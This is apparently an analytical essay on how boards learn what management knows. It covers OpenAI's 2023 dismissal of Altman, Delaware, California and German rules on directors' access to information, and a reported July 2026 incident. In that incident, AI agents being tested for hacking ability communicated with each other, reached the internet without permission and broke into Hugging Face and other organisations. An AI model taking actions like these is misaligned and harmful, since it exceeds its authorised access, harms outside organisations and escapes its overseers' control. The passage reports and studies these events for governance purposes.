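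David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that it matters if directors miss something, even if it turns out to be harmless. Musk's lawyers, who paid him as an expert on nonprofit governance, asked him to assume that Altman had released another model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told colleagues that it didn't need one. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), he answered that a board cannot accept such conduct even if the model proves safe. This seems right as a principle, because a board that tolerates a false report when the result is good can't rely on the next report. But the question was hypothetical, and the evidence for the facts it assumed was weak.

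### Why the directors waited

OpenAI's directors learned about ChatGPT when the public did, but they did not dismiss Altman until almost a year later. Toner says that the problem had gone on for years. According to Fortune (2024), she said the board took so long to act because Altman had an innocent explanation for each incident. She testified that the directors eventually settled on the phrase "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause" (Fortune (2026)). Such a pattern takes time to see, especially for part-time directors who hear about each incident separately.

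Ilya Sutskever, who had been OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, gave a less flattering reason when lawyers questioned him under oath in October 2025. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he says he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year but thought it unfeasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". A series of board departures then changed the balance. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports similar testimony at the trial, where he also said he had long discussed the removal with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

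*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) lists the board's six members in November 2023: Altman, Sutskever, the company's president Greg Brockman, and three directors from outside management (Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Toner). The three outside directors were not a majority, so they could dismiss the chief executive only if one of his own executives voted with them.

To the extent that Sutskever is right, the board failed before late 2023 partly because it didn't act on what it knew. Toner says the directors did try to set up better structures and processes for the board. But those depended on a chief executive they had begun to doubt, and McCauley testified that the nonprofit's structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed.

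### Sutskever's memo

Executives who went around Altman gave the board the information that finally led it to act. Toner says that in October 2023 two of them told directors that they could not trust him, described "psychological abuse", and sent screenshots and documents. They had not felt comfortable sharing this before. Sutskever was having similar conversations with the three outside directors. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him whether he had screenshots.

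Sutskever answered with a 52-page memo. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, using a form of disappearing email. He testified that Altman would have found a way to make the discussions disappear if he had learned of them.

The memo was less well supported than its length suggests. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, as did several accusations that Sutskever did not check. One section described what Altman had told Murati about the views of Jason Kwon, another executive, on sending GPT-4 Turbo to the Deployment Safety Board. Sutskever never asked Kwon about it. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned Sutskever two years later, he did not know whether the panel had reviewed the model or whether Altman had wanted it to. Sutskever also wrote that Altman's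 previous employer, the start-up investor Y Combinator, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this, apparently after a conversation with a third executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap.

Sutskever had suggested in the memo that the board might speak to certain colleagues, but he did not know whether anyone had. When asked why he had not approached the people he named, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He told the lawyer he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", though he had not learned any facts that changed his view.

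Murati's testimony supports the central charge against Altman. She said that he told one person one thing and another person the opposite, and that he was at times deceptive with her and others. The details are less well supported, because the directors, who could no longer rely on Altman, had come to rely heavily on Murati and voted without checking much of what she had passed on.

### Why the dismissal did not hold

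On Friday 17 November 2023, the four directors removed Altman at a meeting held without Brockman. Their public statement said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned as president the same day. Murati became interim chief executive.

By Saturday, the press was reporting that the board, under pressure from investors and employees, wanted both men back. Sutskever recalls that the directors also spoke that weekend to Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, but practical obstacles quickly ended the talks. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming service Twitch. On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new laboratory there. The same day, nearly 670 of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees signed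 a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone who came. Altman returned as chief executive on 22 November, and of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept a seat.

The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it could not stop the staff from leaving, which would have cost OpenAI most of its value. After Microsoft's offer, employees could threaten to leave at little risk to themselves. The directors could have held out only by accepting the company's collapse. Sutskever remembers executives telling the board that destroying OpenAI would be inconsistent with its mission, and Toner replying that it would be consistent.

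Toner denies that the choice was so stark. She says employees heard that OpenAI was finished unless Altman came back at once with a board of his choosing, when other outcomes were possible. Some employees also stood to make a lot of money from an upcoming share sale, and others, she says, feared that Altman would retaliate if he stayed in power. Taylor responds that over 95% of employees, including senior leaders, asked for Altman's return. The signers probably included both people who wanted him back and people who were afraid not to sign, and the 95% figure doesn't show how many were in each group.

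The board also had little evidence it could share. The directors had told almost nobody except their lawyers, because they expected Altman to do everything in his power to stop them. Staff and investors therefore heard the board's conclusion without the evidence for it, much of which consisted of private messages from executives who had not agreed to be named. Within days, the two main sources of that evidence, Murati and Sutskever, had sided with Altman. Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification and wanted Altman to stay because she thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Her name comes first in the copy of the employees' letter that Fan and Nguyen cite, followed by Lightcap's and Kwon's. Sutskever also signed a letter in support of Altman's return.

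A proper inquiry before the vote, with interviews and access to company records, would have given the directors firmer evidence to publish, but it might also have alerted Altman in time for him to prevent the vote. The decision might still have been reversed, since Microsoft would have made the same offer. But secrecy helped the board only until the vote. Afterward, the directors needed to persuade several hundred people, and their secrecy had made that almost impossible.

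### The review and the verdict

In December 2023, the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI put two directors in charge of the review, Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary (OpenAI, 2023). Both had joined the board as part of the agreement that brought Altman back, and the employees' letter had asked for Taylor by name. This could call the review's independence into question, though Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt either man's independence.

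WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between the directors and Altman, rather than from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but had moved too quickly for a full inquiry and had given Altman no opportunity to answer. WilmerHale concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). The new board expressed full confidence in Altman and gave him back his seat.

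These findings contradict Toner less than they seem to. A director can believe that the chief executive misinformed her about safety processes without thinking that any particular product is unsafe, because she may simply no longer be able to find out. WilmerHale also concluded that the old board's public statement, which mainly cited a lack of candour, accurately gave its reasons. The published summary doesn't settle whether Altman had in fact been candid. The full report might, but Toner and McCauley complained in The Economist that OpenAI had not released it to employees, the press or the public.

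OpenAI changed some of the conditions that had left the board uninformed. It tightened its policy on conflicts of interest and created an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. The executives who came forward in October 2023 could perhaps have used such a hotline earlier. However, Campbell testified that she worried that the new directors lacked the "same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. Directors without that experience would find it harder to recognise a misleading report.

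KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury in *Musk v. OpenAI* sided with OpenAI and Altman, and that Musk said he would appeal. His suit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict doesn't settle how honest Altman had been with his directors. The testimony is still useful evidence, but every witness had lived through the dispute, and most had taken a side.

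### What OpenAI's managers did not know

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew |
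|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | An internal team sees some of this activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity | On-call staff trace it to the agents and decide not to stop the evaluation |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, then resumes testing | The leaders in charge don't grasp what the agents have been doing |
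| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | Nobody has yet linked it to OpenAI |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate and connect its agents to the attack | Security staff |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement | The Safety and Security Committee, by this date at the latest |

Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, report that OpenAI knew of the problem as early as late May. That is true of the company as a whole, but a board needs to know who had the information. One team had part of it in May, and the on-call staff had more in June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident didn't know that agents had been communicating, or at least didn't know how serious it was. If they didn't know, even a candid chief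 executive may well have had nothing to tell the board.

In this case the information stayed with lower-level staff, whereas Toner's complaint about 2022 was that the person at the top had information and didn't pass it on. The decision by on-call staff on 27 June that the evaluation could continue probably did most to keep the information from moving up. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". An auditor or a director with access to the records could in principle have found the problem before management did.

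Hugging Face had contained the attack, and the FBI already knew of it, well before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible, according to a Reuters report relayed in Mint's *After rogue AI hack, Hugging Face CEO asks OpenAI for 'radical transparency'*. OpenAI then moved quickly, contacting Hugging Face on or around 20 July and telling the public on 21 July. An unnamed source says in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* that OpenAI had also been in touch with the US government since learning of the breach.

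Much less is public about the directors. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement of 21 July that it was "regularly briefing" the Safety and Security Committee on its new security controls and their effects. A spokesperson added three days later that the committee was overseeing the company's review of the incident (Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026)). Neither statement gives the date of the first briefing. Since OpenAI made the connection with Hugging Face only on 20 July, the committee can hardly have heard of it much before the public did. It would be more useful to know whether anyone told the committee about the security incident of 5 July, because directors could still have asked then why testing was about to resume. The announcement doesn't mention that incident.

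OpenAI commissioned two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how its models had behaved. Their assignment was much narrower than WilmerHale's, which had covered management and governance. OpenAI says it is still reviewing the working practices that shaped its response. State attorneys general may find out more. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company, and others have asked it to preserve internal documents, which could include the committee's papers.

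Other developers found similar incidents only after OpenAI had disclosed its own. Sabin reports that Meta said its models had hacked real systems during testing, and Anthropic announced that it had found evidence of the same thing, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the evaluations went back to April, while Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July. For up to three months, then, Anthropic's managers apparently couldn't have told the board about the breaches, because they didn't know about them either.

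Those dates don't show when Anthropic's directors or the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust heard about the breaches. The trustees' right to advance notice covers only board actions, so it would not have alerted them to the breaches.

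## What may a director demand to see under American law?

The OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 relied heavily on screenshots that executives had sent them. They could also have demanded the company's records, because Delaware gives every director a personal right to inspect them. A director can use this right without a majority vote, so it's one of the few things an outvoted director can do besides give advice. Washington and Texas, where Microsoft and SpaceX are respectively incorporated, give directors similar rights.

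### Delaware's inspection right

Section 220(d) of the Delaware Code lets a director examine the company's books and records, and its "other corporate records", for a purpose reasonably related to being a director. Checking whether a risk report matches the test results behind it should easily qualify. If the company refuses, the director can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's court for company disputes, to order the inspection. The company then has to prove that the director's purpose is improper. The court can use a shortened procedure to decide the case, and can limit the inspection or attach conditions to it.

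Delaware's judges interpret this right broadly. Duane Morris' *Director Access to Corporate Books and Records* quotes a 2019 ruling, in a case brought by the founder of the pizza chain Papa John's, that directors have "virtually unfettered rights" to inspect. But according to Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains Director Right To Information And What Communications Qualify*, a 2016 ruling shows that a director shouldn't simply ask for "all communications", since that could include routine exchanges. A director of an AI developer would do better to name an evaluation, a model version and a date range, but that requires knowing that the evaluation took place.

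The right also covers only records, so it doesn't entitle a director to question an engineer or have a test rerun. If staff never wrote down why they let a test continue, or did so in messages that delete automatically, there may be nothing to inspect. For example, OpenAI had logs of its agents' activity in June 2026 but no document connecting that activity to Hugging Face until 20 July, because nobody had yet made the connection.

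### Kalisman v. Friedman

One of the most cited rulings on directors' access came from a dispute at Morgans Hotel Group. Jason Kalisman was a director of the company and a founding member of its largest shareholder. In March 2013, the other directors were secretly preparing to transfer one of the company's best hotels to investors controlled by a fellow director. When Kalisman asked, the company's lawyer told him that no deal was under consideration. One Friday, he received notice of a board meeting the next day, along with eleven documents totaling 385 pages. He objected to the short notice, but the rest of the board approved the deal.

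Kalisman sued, and the company refused to show him its lawyers' advice. In *Kalisman v. Friedman*, Vice Chancellor Laster (2013) ruled largely in his favour 16 days later. Laster held that a company can't choose which directors receive which information. It also can't normally invoke attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps legal advice confidential, against one of its own directors, because the directors are joint clients of the company's lawyers. The company's fear that Kalisman would misuse the information didn't justify withholding it, since the company could sue him if he did. The ruling was about evidence in a lawsuit rather than a demand under section 220(d), but both rest on the principle that directors need access to the company's information because they are responsible for the company.

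Laster listed three exceptions to a director's right to see privileged material. A director can agree in advance to see less. The board can openly form a special committee with its own lawyers and keep their advice from directors who aren't on it. And once a director and the company become adversaries, the director can no longer expect to be a client of the board's lawyers. According to Reed Smith's *Inside the circle of confidentiality*, the court applied the same three exceptions in 2023.

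These rules also protect chief executives, who usually sit on the board. Directors who want to investigate a chief executive are therefore in a stronger legal position if they form a committee openly. The directors who dismissed Altman worked in secret. If the lawyers they consulted were advising the board and not just the individual directors, Altman might have had a good claim to see that advice, at least what was given before the vote.

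### California's broader right

California gives directors a broader right, at least on paper. Under section 1602, as reproduced in Public.law's *Corporations Code section 1602*, every director has "the absolute right" to inspect and copy records of every kind and to inspect the company's physical properties. The right extends to subsidiaries, and a director may send an agent, such as an engineer who can read the test logs. Directors of California's nonprofit public benefit corporations have the same absolute right under section 6334, but the text in Nonprofit Law Blog's *California* doesn't mention subsidiaries.

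Courts have made exceptions to this "absolute" right. Justice Yegan (1995), in *Havlicek v. Coast-to-Coast Analytical Services*, reasoned that no legislature would want courts to help a director who had announced a plan to steal trade secrets and compete with the company. Justice Krause (2022), in *Fowler v. Golden Pacific Bancorp*, limited the exceptions to extreme cases, such as when there is clear evidence that a director intends to harm the company. Golden Pacific was suing the director, Rick Fowler, but the court held that it couldn't refuse him its records merely because he might use them against it.

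Fowler's case also shows how slow enforcement can be. He demanded the records in September 2018, first tried to obtain them through the company's lawsuit against him, and won a judgment only in March 2020. At the recent pace, a frontier AI developer would release about five models in that time. The company appealed, and before the appeal ended, Fowler lost his seat in a takeover, and with it his right to inspect. The chief executives of Meta and SpaceX can vote directors out, which would end those directors' right to inspect too.

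OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations based in San Francisco, and courts in the two states disagree about whose rule applies. California's Section 1602 covers companies incorporated in other states if their principal office is in California. Yegan applied it to a Delaware company whose only connection with Delaware was its certificate of incorporation. But Laster (2020), in *JUUL Labs v. Grove*, held that only Delaware law governs a stockholder's right to inspect a Delaware company's records, while acknowledging that many authorities disagree. His reasoning would probably apply to directors too. A director who relied on the California rule might therefore have to argue over which state's law applies before seeing any records.

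### Observers, foundation directors and trustees

Section 220(d) covers directors, so board observers can't use it. In *Obasi Investment v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals*, Judge Hardiman (2019) held for a federal appeals court that nonvoting observers don't perform functions similar to those of directors, even when they can influence the board. The case was about liability to investors, not access to records, but Hardiman defined directors by their formal power to manage the company and the duties that come with it, so an observer could hardly use his reasoning to claim a director's rights. Observers must therefore rely on their contracts for access. Stradley Ronon's *Board observers* advises companies to reserve the right in these contracts to withhold papers and exclude the observer from parts of meetings.

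Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano are observers at OpenAI Group but directors of its parent, the OpenAI Foundation. As directors, they can demand the Foundation's own records, including whatever the Group has sent it, but it's doubtful that they can demand the Group's test logs. The Delaware Code mentions subsidiaries' records in its rules for stockholders, but its rule for directors mentions only the records of "the corporation". Kolter or Christiano could argue that these include any records the Foundation is entitled to obtain from the Group by contract. They could also cite section 1602 of California's business corporation law, which covers subsidiaries, but the matching provision for nonprofits, such as the Foundation, doesn't mention them. Neither argument is reliable enough for a director who needs the logs urgently.

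Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds shares, so it has a stockholder's right of inspection, which is much narrower than a director's. Delaware narrowed it further in 2025 by listing the records that stockholders can normally obtain. These include minutes of board and committee meetings, annual financial statements, and materials that directors received "in connection with actions taken by the board". The trust would have to make a demand under oath, give a proper purpose and describe the records it wanted. The list doesn't include test logs, and it might not cover slides from a safety briefing if the directors took no action.

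A stockholder who wants emails, text messages or other unlisted records must show a compelling need and give clear and convincing evidence that those records are necessary (Zeberkiewicz and Mammarella, 2025). Renck (2026), in *Another "Minute About Minutes"*, describes how hard this standard is to meet. Stockholders of the software company Dayforce pointed out that its public account of merger talks differed from the board's minutes, and that some private sessions seemed to have no minutes of their own. In August 2026, the court agreed that they had grounds to investigate but refused to let them see the board's informal materials.

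A proper purpose must also relate to the stockholder's interest as a stockholder. The trust's shares carry no claim on Anthropic's profits, so the trust couldn't easily argue that it was protecting an investment. But it elects directors, and asking how they handled a safety warning seems closely related to that role.

The trust may also be able to get information through the directors it elects. In *Kalisman*, Laster wrote that when a director serves on a board as a stockholder's representative, the stockholder is generally entitled to the same information as the director. Allen Matkins' *California And Vice Chancellor Laster Are 180˚ Apart On The "Circle Of Confidentiality"* describes a 2023 case in which Laster let two investment funds see privileged material from the tenure of a director they had selected. According to the same article, California may be stricter, and California Corporate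 & Securities Law's *Must Designated Directors Keep A Secret?* (2013) identifies an apparent conflict with an older Delaware decision. Anthropic could also argue that its directors serve the company and don't represent the trust, though a sentence in the charter could settle the matter.

### Directors' duty to stay informed

Delaware courts have also given directors a duty to make sure that important information reaches them, since a right to inspect does not help a director who never asks. The duty is named after Caremark, a healthcare company that paid about $250 million after a federal investigation into its payments to doctors. Stockholders sued the directors on the company's behalf for failing to notice the problem. In 1996, Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them the information they need, but that they would be liable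 only for a sustained or systematic failure of oversight.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a case about a bank that paid $50 million in penalties for failing to report suspicious transactions. The court held that directors breach the duty if they utterly fail to set up a reporting system, or if they have one but consciously fail to monitor it. Either way, they must know they aren't doing their job. The bank had a reasonable system, so the claim failed even though the system hadn't caught the problem.

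Few of these claims got far until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Three people had died after eating listeria-contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell. Managers had received warnings about contamination, but the stockholders alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Blue Bell replied that it followed food safety regulations and that managers regularly briefed directors on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed. It reasoned that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the directors had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it themselves.

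The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. The stockholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the board didn't regularly discuss it. They also alleged that managers decided when to report on safety and passed on mostly favourable information, and that employees' safety complaints had no established route to the directors. The board allegedly treated the first crash as a public relations problem and didn't ask whether the aircraft should keep flying. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing, so the court never decided whether the allegations were true. Boeing also agreed to add a director with safety expertise and to create an ombudsperson for employees' concerns.

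Before filing their complaint against Boeing, the stockholders used their inspection rights to obtain more than 600,000 pages from the company. Under the 2025 amendments, stockholders can still get minutes and use them to show that a board never discussed safety. The allegations against Boeing were so damaging because they covered what managers knew at the time, and stockholders would now find that much harder to show.

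### Officers' duty to report upward

Until 2023, it was unclear whether officers, the senior executives whom a board appoints, had a similar duty of oversight. Laster held that year that they do, in a case against McDonald's former head of human resources, whom stockholders accused of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. Officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information within their area of responsibility, and must deal with serious warning signs or report them upward. The chief executive's area is the whole company. At an AI developer, an executive in charge of safety who deliberately hid an alarming test result from the chief executive and the board could breach that duty.

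This duty wouldn't have solved the problem at OpenAI in June 2026, when on-call staff noticed suspicious activity and let the evaluation continue. Those staff were probably not officers, and even an officer who should have reported the activity would be liable only for acting in bad faith, not for misjudging its importance.

It's also hard to enforce the duty against an officer who conceals something. The claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to sue, but it can't do so if it doesn't know about the warning. Stockholders can sue in the company's name only if they show that the board can't decide impartially. At McDonald's, the court later dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded to the warnings. It also dismissed the stockholders' claim against the executive, because those directors could decide impartially whether to sue him.

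Section 141(e) gives directors less reason to investigate for themselves, because it protects those who rely in good faith on officers' reports. A part-time board couldn't function if its members had to check every number. But the rule doesn't protect a board that has never received a safety report, because it has nothing to rely on. Reliance must also be in good faith, so directors who had come to believe that a chief executive was misleading them couldn't safely rely on his unsupported word about safety.

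These rules give directors little incentive to inspect anything, though a conscientious director would do so anyway. A director who accepts a plausible report is well protected, but one who examines the logs and finds something alarming may be liable if she then does nothing.

### Is AI safety "mission critical"?

OpenAI and Anthropic would find it hard to argue that model safety is a side issue, because both companies were founded to develop AI safely and models are their main product. But food and aircraft manufacturers must follow detailed safety laws, while AI developers have largely written their own safety standards. This difference could decide a case, because the successful claims have usually involved violations of law.

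Cybersecurity is the closest comparison. In 2020, the software company SolarWinds discovered that hackers had used its products to reach thousands of its customers. Stockholders alleged that its directors had received no report on cybersecurity for more than two years. The Court of Chancery accepted that cybersecurity was critical to such a company. But it dismissed the claim in 2022 because the directors had assigned the subject to committees and the company hadn't broken a law that set a standard for its security. The judge said an extreme case of mishandled business risk might be different, but he didn't think this was one.

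Directors have to be free to take business risks, and judges who know how a decision turned out can't easily assess it fairly. This is a good reason for courts to be cautious when a developer releases a model that later disappoints or loses money. It's less persuasive when the risk falls mostly on outsiders who never agreed to bear it. Even so, a stockholder suing over a dangerous model would have a much stronger case if the company had broken a law. New state laws on frontier AI set some of the standards that were missing. Hacking laws may also apply when a developer's AI agents break into another company's systems, but these laws generally require intent, and it isn't clear whose intent would count.

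A stockholder could also base a claim on OpenAI's charter, which requires the Group's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security matters. The stockholder could argue that directors who knowingly ignored a danger had violated the charter and not merely taken a business risk. No court has tested this argument. The directors would point out that OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, which management briefs. A committee that meets and receives reports is strong evidence against a claim that no system exists, even if the reports leave out the most important facts.

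A larger company with no board process for AI safety would look more like Boeing. But because such a company earns most of its money from advertising or software, it could also argue more plausibly that AI isn't mission critical.

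## How does a German supervisory board oversee managers it cannot instruct?

A German supervisory board can't instruct the management board it monitors, whereas a Delaware board can give its chief executive orders. Companies that take the European legal form, the SE, may choose a single board instead of two, but Frankfurt School's *OECD Factbook 2027 Corporate Governance in Germany* notes that most German SEs have kept both.

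Germany's Stock Corporation Act entitles the supervisory board to regular reports, a right the Delaware Code does not give American directors. The legal database juris carries an official English translation of the Act, with the text as of February 2023.

### Powers short of an order

Under section 76, the management board manages the company "on its own responsibility", and section 111(4) bars the company from transferring management measures to the supervisory board. Supervisory board members who thought a product was dangerous could say so, but they couldn't order managers to withdraw it.

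A supervisory board can block some decisions in advance. Section 111(4) of the German Stock Corporation Act requires either the company's by-laws or the supervisory board to list types of transactions that need the board's consent. A typical list covers large acquisitions, loans and new plants. Klaus Hopt, a company lawyer at the Max Planck Institute in Hamburg, writes in *Der Aufsichtsrat* (Hopt, 2019) that the board must have a list but that what goes on it is a business decision, although in special cases the board may have no real choice. The board can't leave the vote on the list to a committee.

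If the supervisory board refuses consent, managers can appeal to the shareholders' meeting, which can overrule the refusal by a three-quarters majority. But few managers would want to argue with their supervisors in front of shareholders. A bigger gap in the board's control is that managers don't need its consent to leave a defect unfixed.

The supervisory board also appoints the managers, for up to five years at a time. Under section 84, it can dismiss them early only for "grave cause", such as gross breach of duty, inability to manage the company, or a vote of no confidence by the shareholders' meeting. A dismissal takes effect at once and stands, even if the manager sues, unless a final court ruling overturns it.

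According to Hopt, most German lawyers think that a grave cause for dismissing a manager must objectively exist, and that the supervisory board has discretion only over whether to act on it. The board therefore needs evidence that would satisfy a judge. OpenAI's directors didn't need to prove anything in court when they dismissed Sam Altman, but under German law they might have had to, and their unchecked screenshots would have been weak evidence.

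In ordinary times, a supervisory board influences managers mostly through advice. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 1991 that advice is the main way to supervise decisions about the future. Managers have reason to listen because the board also decides whether to renew their contracts.

After a failure, the supervisory board may have to act against managers even if it doesn't want to. Oxford Law Blogs (2022) traces this to the 1997 ARAG/Garmenbeck ruling, in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice required a supervisory board to sue a manager who has violated his duties. More cases have followed, particularly since the financial crisis.

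### The reports that managers owe

A supervisory board gets the information it needs primarily from the management board's reports, according to *Aktien- und GmbH-Recht* (2026), lecture slides from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU). Section 90 sets out what managers must report and when.

| Subject | When managers must report |
|---|---|
| Planned business policy and corporate planning, including departures from earlier targets | At least once a year, and promptly if the situation changes |
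| Profitability | At the meeting on the annual accounts |
| Sales and the state of the business | At least every quarter |
| Transactions that may significantly affect profits or liquidity | If possible, early enough for the supervisory board to respond |
| Other important events | When they occur, to the supervisory board's chair |
| Any other matter concerning the company | Whenever the supervisory board or one of its members asks |

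The first four subjects cover plans and money. Bad news from a laboratory doesn't fall under any of them until it threatens the business, so managers would have to report it as an important event, and they are the first to judge whether it is important. The chair receives that report and must tell the other members by the next meeting. That could be months away, because Section 110 requires a listed company's supervisory board to meet only twice in each half of the year.

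The right to demand a report is more useful, because a single member can exercise it. The report goes to the whole supervisory board, so the member can't get a private reply. *The Supervisory Board of the AG in Germany*, a guide by the law firm Rose & Partner, points out that managers can't refuse by citing trade secrets. The company has some protection, because a member who discloses its secrets without permission can go to prison for up to a year, or up to two years if the company is listed.

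Section 111(2) lets the supervisory board inspect the company's books, records and assets. The board can send one of its members or hire experts to do this. The right belongs to the board as a body, so a member acting alone can't inspect records, though she can demand a report from the managers. A Delaware director can inspect records on her own but can't demand a report. The right to a report is better for someone who doesn't know which records exist, because managers have to collect the facts for her. But managers also write the report, and a German member can't check it against the records unless her colleagues agree.

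The chair can also obstruct oversight. The research service of the German parliament, the Bundestag (2016), considered a case in which the chair of a supervisory board, without consulting the other members, refused to look into a tip the board had received about misconduct by the chief executive. The note starts from the principle that the supervisory board must monitor the chief executive. Under section 110, any member could demand a meeting, to be held within two weeks of the invitation, and could call it herself if the chair did nothing. However, members who never hear about the tip would not know to use this right.

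Companies often have an "information order", internal rules on when, how often and how fully managers report to the supervisory board. The law firm Gleiss Lutz (2022) found such rules at many of the companies it surveyed. Only about a quarter gave the supervisory board its own budget, and most of those boards could decide for themselves how to spend it. A board without a budget can still hire experts at the company's expense, but managers may learn about an investigation from the experts' bill.

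### What a missing or false report costs

If managers fail to deliver a report under section 90, or don't comply with an inspection under section 111(2), the court that keeps the company register must compel them with penalty payments. Section 407 caps each payment at €5,000, which an executive at a large company would hardly notice. The penalty also works only when somebody knows a report is missing, so it can't reveal a fact that managers have kept entirely to themselves.

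The criminal penalties are much heavier but cover less conduct. Under section 400, a manager faces up to three years in prison for misrepresenting or concealing the company's circumstances in overviews of its assets, in statements to the shareholders' meeting, or in information the Act requires him to give an auditor. The section doesn't mention reports to the supervisory board. A false overview of the company's assets may well be a crime whoever receives it, but giving the board a false account of a safety test probably isn't a crime under this section.

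A manager who misleads the supervisory board about safety therefore mainly risks dismissal and a claim for damages. The claim is a serious threat because under section 93 managers have to prove that they acted with due care, but the supervisory board first has to find out that it was misled.

### May members question employees?

German lawyers have argued for decades about whether a supervisory board may question staff without going through management. Campos Nave (2008) writes in *Durchbrechung der Informationsvorherrschaft des Vorstands durch den Aufsichtsrat* that, under the prevailing view at the time, members could talk directly to employees only to discuss who should succeed a manager or when they had a concrete suspicion of serious misconduct by the management board.

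The majority argued mainly that a supervisory board may not manage the company. In their view, summoning employees interferes with the managers' authority and shows the whole company that the supervisory board distrusts its managers. Many lawyers also read section 90 as a limit. They reasoned that because the Act makes managers responsible for informing the supervisory board, the supervisory board should get its information from them.

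Campos Nave found it odd that the people under supervision should supply the data for it. He thought that if the Act lets a supervisory board bring in outside experts, the board should also be able to ask the company's own auditors, who know more and cost less. The government's corporate governance commission had drawn the opposite conclusion, reasoning that because the provision mentions outside experts, the board isn't meant to use employees who take instructions from managers. Campos Nave replied that the text doesn't support this, and that even reading the company's books requires some authority over the staff who keep them.

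As a compromise, he proposed writing regular conversations with the head of internal audit into the information order. The supervisory board would normally arrange other interviews through management, but it could approach employees directly if managers refused or if asking managers first would defeat the purpose.

In 2019 the restrictive view was probably still the majority view, but Hopt saw it slowly losing support as German lawyers looked at practice abroad. The Federal Court of Justice had also weakened it in a 2018 ruling on hiring experts. The court warned that managers could otherwise in effect prevent their own supervision by choosing what to pass on. Dörte Poelzig, a law professor at Leipzig, quotes the ruling in *Vertrauen wiedergewinnen!* (2021), a magazine issue from the Audit Committee Institute, which is associated with the accounting firm KPMG. She argues that supervisory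 boards need direct access to internal auditors, risk managers and compliance staff, who often hold the most relevant information.

Poelzig takes the fear of damage to working relationships seriously and rejects unrestricted questioning of junior staff. Under her proposal, only the full supervisory board or its chair could question employees, and only the heads of central departments. They would have to weigh the harm to managers' authority each time.

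Some lawyers worry that supervisory board members with a right to question employees would become liable for not using it. Poelzig thinks this would happen only in exceptional cases, since a board can normally choose its sources. But in a crisis, the Federal Court of Justice requires the board to use every source it has. The risk of liability is a poor reason to deny the right to members who want the information, even though it should concern those who would rather not know.

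The restrictive view also has a practical flaw that its supporters have not fully resolved. It lets board members question staff only once they suspect managers of serious misconduct, but staff are often the people who could give them grounds for suspicion. If a worried engineer has told only her team leader, a supervisory board that has heard nothing cannot use this exception to question her.

### Volkswagen

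Volkswagen's supervisory board found out in 2015 how little it knew about the company's diesel engines. Software in the cars recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as American rules allowed.

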